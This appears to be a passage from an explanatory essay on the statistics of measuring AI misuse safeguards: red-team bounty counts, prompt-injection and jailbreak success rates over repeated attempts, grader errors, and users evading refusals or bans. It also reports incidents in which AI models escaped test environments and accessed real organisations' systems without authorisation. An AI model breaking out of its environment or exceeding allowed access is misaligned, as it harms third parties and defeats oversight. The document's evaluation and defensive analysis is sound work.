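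Many users who stayed after a refusal were also trying again. Across the 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which prompted the model to generate another reply. In a spot check, that reply often contained the content the model had just refused to give.

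To estimate harm prevented, an evaluator would need to replace "sent another message" with an outcome closer to harm. For fraud, this could be a victim's or bank's confirmed report that investigators can trace to an account. The company would need to follow users who were refused and users who were answered for the same period, across new conversations and, where possible, new accounts. It would also need to record whether each answer was usable and whether each refused user later got the same help from the chatbot or elsewhere.

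This comparison would also need many cases. Suppose one answered request in 1,000 leads to a confirmed fraud, and a refusal halves that rate. An evaluator would need about 47,000 refused requests and as many comparable answered ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest of Kireyev's 13 datasets has 5,943 refusals.

More data wouldn't help with requests that a model always refuses. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the risky messages in its dataset, and its refusals were so predictable that Kireyev had to leave it out of the 13. If a model never answers the most serious requests, neither this method nor random release has anything to compare for them.

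## What chance does to a search for failures

When there are no answered requests to compare with refused ones, evaluators can still look for failures by red teaming, running automated audits, or searching logs and incident reports. The number they find depends partly on luck. A second team with the same skill, time and target could find a different number, so if a search finds fewer failures after a company adds a safeguard, the drop may be due only to luck.

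### Anthropic's red-team counts

Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four classifier systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get harmful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate and a one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large in the newer system's favour if that system were no harder to break than the older one.

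| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval | p against the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.11 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.15 |

The p-values come from an exact test. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to it and the older system, or 24.5%. If the two were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier. The probability that two or fewer did is

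Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15 − k), for k = 0, 1 and 2, which is 0.25.

The newer system had a lower rate of vulnerabilities in all three comparisons, but none of them is convincing alone. Together, the newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test gives p = 0.045. That is moderate evidence that the newer designs are harder to break as a group, but it is weakened because the pooling was done after the results were known. Showing that one new system had halved the older system's rate would take about 2.5 million queries to each.

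The campaigns also differed in ways that a significance test cannot correct for. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave attackers practice questions with the marking criteria. The higher reward and the practice questions probably helped the attackers, so these two systems may be better than their counts suggest. But the new questions may have been harder, and Anthropic cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only a few questions, which could have discouraged people from pursuing them.

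Discovery times are even harder to compare. The only vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues noted that every other system had a shorter minimum. But a minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises. If discovery times were spread evenly between 10 and 100 hours, the fastest of 13 finds would take about 16 hours on average, and a single find would take 55.

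The results also depend on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Automated searchers can change the result even more. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, a red-teaming system built on Claude. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. Each figure comes from a single discovery, so luck could have greatly affected both. Still, if the two searchers had the same constant chance of success per request, Anvil would be at least 235 times faster in only about one of 236 comparisons. In another test, people spent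 430 hours on a biological safety classifier and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions. A company that had only the human results might have credited its safeguards with stopping attacks that the searchers had failed to find.

### What a search without failures shows

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

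Anthropic, for example, tested how well Claude Opus 5 resists prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material such as a web page take control of an AI agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. That limit applies only to scenarios like those tested.

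Some common statistical methods don't show this uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which Manapat used for Stripe's fraud estimates, gives an interval from 0 to 0 when the log contains no failures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out this fault and contrasts bootstrap intervals with two more cautious kinds, which still show some uncertainty when every observed result is zero.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a test would find no failures in a system that does fail. The largest of the eight public test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the well-known AdvBench has 520.

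| True failure rate | No failures in 520 trials | In 2,100 | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these probabilities to argue against dismissing safety tests altogether. Finding no failures in 520 trials is good evidence that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, because that result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even one failure would favour the lower rate, since a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. But finding no failures is very weak evidence for a rate of 0.05% over 0.1%, because it is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. The same test set can therefore give strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

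An evaluator who checks for many kinds of failure needs a wider margin. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with limits that must hold for every unseen kind at once. Suppose an audit looks for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in 10,000 answers and finds none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of any one kind chosen beforehand. A simple correction raises the limit to about 6 in 10,000 so that it holds for all 20 kinds with 95% confidence.

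Comparing two versions of a system takes far more trials than setting a limit for one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rare failure rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² trials.

If a safeguard halves the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, detecting the difference takes about 470,000 trials of each version, with and without the safeguard. Showing that one version's failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000 takes only 30,000 trials without a failure. An evaluator can therefore have good evidence that failures are rare without knowing whether the safeguard made them rarer.

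Another approach is to estimate each prompt's probability of producing the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, instead of only recording whether a failure occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the sample gets larger, and used 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probabilities among 100,000. The forecasts can change with the choice of test prompts, and they won't cover a kind of request that the sample lacks.

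### How many separate trials a search contains

These calculations assume independent trials, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If a model resists one version of a prompt, it will probably resist the others too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The limit after a test without failures then rises from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

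Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that Claude 2 gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic did not report how many answers were bad. Four to 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been bad, so the rate per answer could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

Collecting only one answer per prompt doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single answer from a small Llama model differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a test with one to three answers per prompt can easily miss a prompt that sometimes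 produces a failure.

Wording also affects the results. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) wrote five new versions of each of 2,000 harmless requests. Models sometimes refused one version and accepted another with the same meaning. A test that words each request only one way could therefore give a different refusal rate if someone else had written it.

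Human red teaming is the least like a series of independent trials, because attackers learn from each reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 queries, choosing each in light of the last, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial would need another person, or at least a fresh start. By that standard, the 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final system amount to far fewer trials, and one skilled person could account for several finds in another campaign. The red-team counts are therefore probably more uncertain than their intervals indicate.

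### What repeated attempts do to a failure rate

A low failure rate per attempt can still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Chouldechova and colleagues make the same calculation for 392 attempts and get 98%. This also affects how effective a safeguard appears, as the next table shows for a filter that halves an attacker's chance of success on each attempt.

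| Attempts | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 8% |

The filter is the same in every row. It would stop half of the people who try once but hardly anyone willing to try 500 times, so an evaluator needs to know how persistent real attackers are. A filter would also reduce the number of attempts if it made each one slower or more expensive, or led to account bans, but the table doesn't include that benefit.

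In practice, the chance of at least one success usually rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested several Claude models against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives those for the two later models.

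| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

A likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the success rate is 43%, instead of the 63% it would be if every request had a 1% chance, because more attempts don't help with the impossible half.

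*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have still not succeeded is approximately

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where α and β set the curve's shape, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success. With α = 0.5, for example, making 100 times as many attempts cuts the remaining share to a tenth. An evaluator can therefore use the spread between requests to predict success after many attempts, whereas the average alone would exaggerate it. The prediction fails if attackers learn as they go, because the model assumes that the chance for each request stays the same.

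For some systems, companies now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports that, in one test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards helped, but an attacker who made 200 attempts would still succeed more often than not. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts even without the safeguards, so adding them could not have improved the measured result.

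### When grader errors outnumber failures

The grader also makes errors, and these matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 harmful answers per 100,000 and the grader detects 90% of them. The grader also wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless answers, or about 50 per 100,000. A new safeguard then halves the number of harmful answers.

| Per 100,000 answers | Before | After | Change |
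|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Harmful answers that the grader flags | 9 | 4.5 | −50% |
| Harmless answers that the grader flags | 50 | 50 | None |
| Total flags | 59 | 54.5 | −8% |

The safeguard cut harm in half, but the measured rate fell by only 8%. Detecting such a small fall would take about 4.4 million answers from each version, compared with 470,000 if the grader made no mistakes.

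An evaluator could subtract the expected 50 false alarms, but only with a very accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator thinks the rate is 0.04% when it is really 0.05%, the error is 10 per 100,000, as large as the original number of harmful answers. Having people read the flagged answers works better, provided they can recognise the false alarms. The evaluator would then need about 520,000 answers from each version to make up for the harmful ones the grader misses, but people would have to read only about 600 flagged answers in total.

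Recent studies show that the choice of grader can determine the result. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, a widely used program that automatically attacks a model and scores its answers. Most of Garak's built-in graders follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words. The researchers compared Garak's verdicts with an AI grader's verdicts on the same answers. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of answers in six of those categories.

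They then used a second AI model as a reference for the 22 categories. The built-in graders agreed with it 72% of the time and the AI grader 89%, although the built-in graders did better in four categories. The estimated success rate for a category could shift by up to 33 percentage points. The reference model also made errors, agreeing with a human on 93% of 200 answers, but those errors are too few to explain disagreements on more than half the answers.

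*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four AI graders with human judgements of 6,642 answers that models gave under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than guessing. This result probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers included only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, which removed the obvious refusals that are easiest to judge. Still, people judged only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers harmful, so an evaluator who trusted the flags would have greatly overstated the number of successful attacks.

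In one comparison, an attack that tries many versions of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correcting for these errors. Repetition gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is 5% in 100 harmless answers and 99% in 10,000. A test that collects that many answers per request and counts a single flagged answer as a failure can therefore report a failure for nearly every request, even if the system never fails.

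People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. With so few serious cases, one disputed verdict can greatly change the measured rate. If a stricter grader rejected the only vulnerability found in Anthropic's final classifier system, the system's rate would fall to zero, while one more success would double it.

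### Choosing the best of several results

Developers often test many versions of a safeguard and keep the one with the fewest failures. Suppose ten versions are equally good, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and the developer tests each in 1,000 trials. Their measured rates will vary, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.69 percentage points.

The lowest of ten such results is typically about 1.54 standard deviations below the average, or 3.9%. The developer would seem to have found a version with about a fifth fewer failures, although all ten versions are equally good. If the developer separately tests each version for an improvement on a known 5% rate, with a 5% risk of a false positive each time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to be an improvement.

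Testing the chosen version again on new prompts removes this bias, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over. The second test should use the same grader and conditions as the first, and the developer should report the result whatever it is. Repeating the second test until one result looks good would bring the bias back. The developer should also check the grader's accuracy on the winning version, which may have won because the grader missed more of its failures.

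Testing a safeguard only on prompts that previously drew harmful answers can make it look effective even if it does nothing. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 prompts harmfully 20% of the time. About 200 prompts will draw harmful answers in the first run. If the company keeps only those 200, adds a useless safeguard and runs them again, about 40 will draw harmful answers, so the safeguard will appear to have prevented 80% of them. OpenAI collected its "challenging prompts" because earlier models misbehaved on them, so comparing those original failures with a new model's answers could show the same false improvement. Running both the old and new models again on the same prompts avoids this error.

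### Estimating what two searches both missed

Two searches can help estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 30 different failures in a chatbot and another finds 40, with 12 appearing on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures there are, its own 40 finds imply a total of

30 × 40 / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 58 different failures, so both teams probably missed the same 42 or so others. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. Chance makes the estimate imprecise. With an overlap of only 12, a standard 95% interval for the total number of failures runs from about 75 to 145.

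The method assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a failure the first team found than any other failure. This is rarely true, because some failures are easier to find and both teams may use the same tools or read the same research. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too low. If there were another 100 failures that occurred only in a language neither team speaks, the teams would still find 30 and 40 failures with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200.

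Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one team searches for fraud and the other for dangerous medical advice, their lists will barely overlap, and the estimated total may be far too high. The estimate would also rise, to 133, if someone missed three of the 12 matches because the teams described them differently.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026) gives an example from another field, in which an AI agent had to estimate how many different documents a group of sources contained. Counting the documents gave too high a total because the sources held copies and near-copies of the same text. The agent said it used capture-recapture but never carried it out. A corrected attempt came closer to the true number but was still too high, so using the right method doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

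It is safest to treat a capture-recapture estimate from two similar teams as a rough minimum. The company could improve the estimate by comparing searches that differ more, such as an automated audit and a search by people who had not seen the audit's results.

Neither search can reveal a blind spot that both share, but evaluators can look for one by testing the search. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one. If it instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio falls to 1.5, and finding nothing is much weaker evidence of safety. Kaur writes that laboratories often have suitable reference models but almost never publish how well their searches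 did on them.

### Incidents found in logs, news and databases

A search can also increase the number of known incidents without any change in how often they happen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems, which prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Before the review, no such cases from those tests were known.

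The review covered more than 140,000 cases, according to Mandiner's *Újabb AI-modell szabadult el az interneten* (2026). Three incidents in 140,000 cases is about 21 per million, with a 95% interval from 4 to 63. This calculation assumes that the incidents were independent and that the review missed none. But Anthropic traced the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner that left the models connected to the internet, so they shared a cause. The number of incidents in another batch of tests could therefore depend mostly on whether someone made the same mistake.

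Searches of news reports and public incident databases have more gaps. If two databases list 30 and 40 incidents with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100 (30 × 40 / 12). If both collect their cases from the same newspapers, they might have 24 in common, and the estimate would fall to 50 even though the number of incidents was the same. Both could also miss incidents that companies kept private or that victims never connected with a chatbot. Repeated reports can instead inflate the count, because one incident described in five articles can look like five.

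Reports also arrive late. If a company adds a filter in June and an evaluator searches the news in July, incidents from the spring will have had months to come to light, while most of those from late June may still be unknown. The filter will seem to have worked even if it did nothing. A fairer comparison would give incidents from both periods the same time to surface, for example by counting only those reported within 90 days of happening, and would use the same databases and search terms for both. Even then, the filter could seem to have failed if its launch led journalists to look harder for incidents.

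## From blocked requests to harm prevented

Searches of logs and news can find only harm that happened. To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevented, an evaluator has to start with the requests it refused and work out what each refusal changed.

Refusing a fraudster's request for a fake letter does not prevent fraud if the fraudster still gets the letter by rewording the request, opening another account or asking another company's chatbot. It also prevents no fraud if the fraudster has no addresses to send the letter to and no way to collect the money.

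A count of refusals can also leave out harm that the safeguard prevented by deterring people from asking. Someone who has heard that the chatbot refuses to write fake letters, or that the company reports people to the police, may never try. If the safeguard deterred every fraudster, there would be no refusals to count.

### Why blocked requests might fall

Suppose a company starts banning accounts after repeated violations, and the number of harmful requests its filter blocks falls from 1,000 a month to 600. The bans may have deterred people, but users may also have learned to get past the filter or lost interest for unrelated reasons.

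The company should first check how many harmful requests the filter now misses, which graders can estimate from a sample of allowed traffic.

| Harmful requests per month | Before the bans | After, if users evade the filter | After, if fewer people try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Missed | 250 | 650 | 150 |
| Total | 1,250 | 1,250 | 750 |
| Recall | 80% | 48% | 80% |

If people are evading the filter, they are trying as often as before and succeeding more often. If the total has fallen from 1,250 to 750, the company still has to find out whether the bans caused the drop. As with the fraud filter, it can use a country without the bans as a comparison. If harmful requests fell by 10% there, the company would have expected 1,125 without the bans, so the bans account for 375 of the 500-request drop.

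The people behind those 375 requests may have given up or gone to another company. Only the other company can see the new arrivals, so telling these cases apart requires companies to share what they know, which they sometimes do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign of fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics, which Anthropic found after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform.

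### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists call this kind of movement "displacement" and have measured it for decades. Much of the research concerns situational crime prevention, or making a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting, for example with better locks or street lighting. Critics of these measures often assume that criminals will go somewhere else.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations that allowed some check for displacement. One evaluation can contain several checks, such as whether burglars moved to the next street and whether they switched to stealing cars, and there were 574 in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and 27% showed the opposite, a "diffusion of benefit", in which crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't target. In the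 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that the numbers are only a general guide, because many of the studies had weak designs and most could not compare displacement with the gains. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) came to a similar conclusion about policing that concentrates on particular places. They called displacement "far from inevitable" and thought diffusion of benefits was more likely.

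This research is a good reason not to assume that every refused user gets the same help elsewhere, but it doesn't show what percentage do. Displacement may be much more common with chatbots, because a fraudster can open another one in seconds, while a burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets. On the other hand, someone who asks on impulse may not bother to try again. There could also be a diffusion of benefit if someone who is refused a fake letter assumes that the chatbot won't write a false invoice either.

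### What refused and banned AI users did next

Reports from AI companies describe how users have got around refusals. In a Chinese surveillance operation that Anthropic disrupted, Claude refused to produce a report on people whom the authorities considered a threat to stability. The user prompted it again and got guidance that named 10 private citizens to target. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware. A log would count those refusals as successes, but Claude's safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

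Bans present the same difficulty, because one actor can use many accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The clearest case of substitution began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and to evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access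 within days, and the research continued. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Its classifier had worked perfectly by the usual measures, because it blocked every exchange about the original application. But it denied the researchers help only to the extent that the competitor's model was worse at the same work.

A substitute can be much worse than the model it replaces. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the case shows why an evaluator needs to ask how good a substitute was, as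 well as whether one existed.

Sometimes the user goes ahead without the model and still does little harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway. OpenAI found matching posts on several platforms, but most had no engagement, and the most-viewed YouTube video had been watched four times. According to the user's report, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. There may have been little harm for the refusal to prevent, but nobody knows whether a plan written with ChatGPT's help would have reached more people.

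Banned users also turn up at other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI disrupted in 2024. In another case, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given Russian-speaking malware developers abilities they could not have got from public sources. If that is right, a filter that blocked all their requests would at most have slowed them down.

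We can't estimate from these cases how often displacement happens. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel operations rather than typical misuse, and many of the people in them had state backing or a business to protect. Investigators are more likely to write about someone who came back than someone who gave up, which makes displacement look more common than it is. But they can also miss people who moved where investigators can't see them. A surveillance platform that one user built with Claude for Mali's intelligence service runs entirely on local models, so banning the user had no effect on it. Ordinary fraudsters are probably less determined than the people in these reports, although Kireyev found persistent users retrying refused requests in everyday chatbot traffic.

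### Multiplying the steps together

An evaluator can turn these possibilities into an estimate by treating them as a chain. Suppose a filter correctly refuses 1,000 harmful requests. Without the filter, 60% would have received usable help. Of those users, 90% don't succeed on retrying, and half of the remainder have no equally good substitute. The number of cases in which the filter denied someone help is

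1,000 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 270.

All three percentages are uncertain. The table gives a plausible range for each, and shows how the answer changes if only that percentage varies.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Cases of help denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have received usable help | 60% | 30–80% | 135–360 |
| Don't succeed on retrying | 90% | 70–95% | 210–285 |
| Have no equal substitute | 50% | 20–80% | 108–432 |

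The answer is 42 with every percentage at its lowest and 608 with every percentage at its highest. Those extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three percentages vary independently, the answer has a 90% chance of falling between about 90 and 420. This range is narrower, but the assumptions behind it are also guesses.

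Substitution can change the estimate fourfold, compared with less than threefold for usable help and about 1.4-fold for retries. It is also the step a company knows least about. The company can estimate usable help by generating the withheld answers offline, and retries by following users across sessions and linked accounts, but it can't tell from its logs what people find elsewhere.

Measuring retries more precisely would therefore do little to improve the estimate, while even a simple test of substitutes could improve it a lot. For example, testers could try 200 of the refused requests on other tools available that month and compare the results with the answers the filter withheld. If half the requests had no equal substitute, the 95% interval would be about 43% to 57%, and the range due to this step would shrink from 108–432 to about 233–307. This assumes that users would find the same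 tools as the testers. The testers should also judge how reliable each tool is. If a tool gives ten answers and only an expert can tell which one works, it isn't an equal substitute for a novice. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its draft scale for jailbreaks, where unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain.

Each percentage has to be measured among the people it is applied to. Half of all refused users may have no substitute, but those who would have received usable help may be asking for simpler things that are easier to find elsewhere. If only 30% of them lack a substitute, the estimate falls from 270 to 162. The evaluator should also count each person's project once, because a user who sends the same refused request 20 times has been denied help at most once.

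The chain starts with refused requests, so it leaves out anyone the filter deterred. Suppose that another 200 people would have asked if they had not expected a refusal. They don't retry, so only the first and third steps apply, and the filter denied help in another

200 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 60 cases,

for a total of 330. The 200 would be hard to estimate. A comparison like the one between countries with and without bans could give a rough figure.

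### From help denied to harm

To work out how much harm was prevented, the evaluator must also estimate what share of these people would have gone on to cause harm. This is the weakest step because it depends on what people would have done with the answers. Even those who meant harm could have failed for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a bank stopping a payment or a platform removing fake accounts.

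If the share is between 1% and 20%, the best guess of 270 implies about 3 to 54 harms prevented. The full range of 42 to 608 implies anywhere from less than one to about 120. The uncertainty therefore grows from a factor of about 14 for help denied to a factor of about 290 for harm prevented.

For fraud, confirmed reports from victims and banks could narrow the range of estimates. There are hardly any biological weapons cases to learn from, and an average across blocked requests would mean little anyway. If one person in 10,000 could cause a catastrophe, almost all of the expected harm comes from that person, who is also likely to be more persistent than the others and better at finding substitutes for the blocked help. For such harms, a company can reasonably report only the help it denied and say that it has not estimated how much harm this prevented.

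### Safety cases that estimate risk

Some researchers have also used test results to estimate the remaining risk as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, and in the other, that safeguards control a model with dangerous capabilities.

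*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. It follows the five steps in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body. The developer defines the threat, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence before release, gathers more after release, and makes the overall argument. In the example, the threat comes from novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

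Clymer and colleagues measure how long a person takes to succeed, rather than whether a retry succeeds. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after a given time. The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

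The developer then compares the risk with and without the assistant. In each scenario,

risk = number of attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success depends on how long a person is willing to spend. Safeguards lower it by using up some of that time. If t weeks of useful work also require E weeks of getting past safeguards, then

chance of success after t + E weeks with safeguards = chance after t weeks without them.

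Suppose 100 people make an attempt each year. Eighty will spend four weeks on it, and the other 20 will spend 12 weeks. With safeguards in place, they spend half of their time getting past them, which leaves the first group only two weeks for the rest of the attempt and the second group only six.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, four weeks | 1% | 5% | 1% |
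| Chance of success, 12 weeks | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | 1.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

The assistant adds 6.2 successes a year without safeguards and 1.0 with them, so the safeguards prevent 5.2 a year. The developer multiplies the number of successes by the damage per success to estimate the risk, then compares it with a limit set in advance.

If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, E falls to almost nothing and the figure of 1.0 rises back towards 6.2. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers to keep searching for jailbreaks after release. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, they want the developer to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices need time to make progress. The approach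 is much harder to justify for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

The model rests on six assumptions, and Clymer and colleagues say openly that some of them are false:

- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
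- Safeguards don't change what people ask or in what order.
- People need only a fixed number of answers per day.

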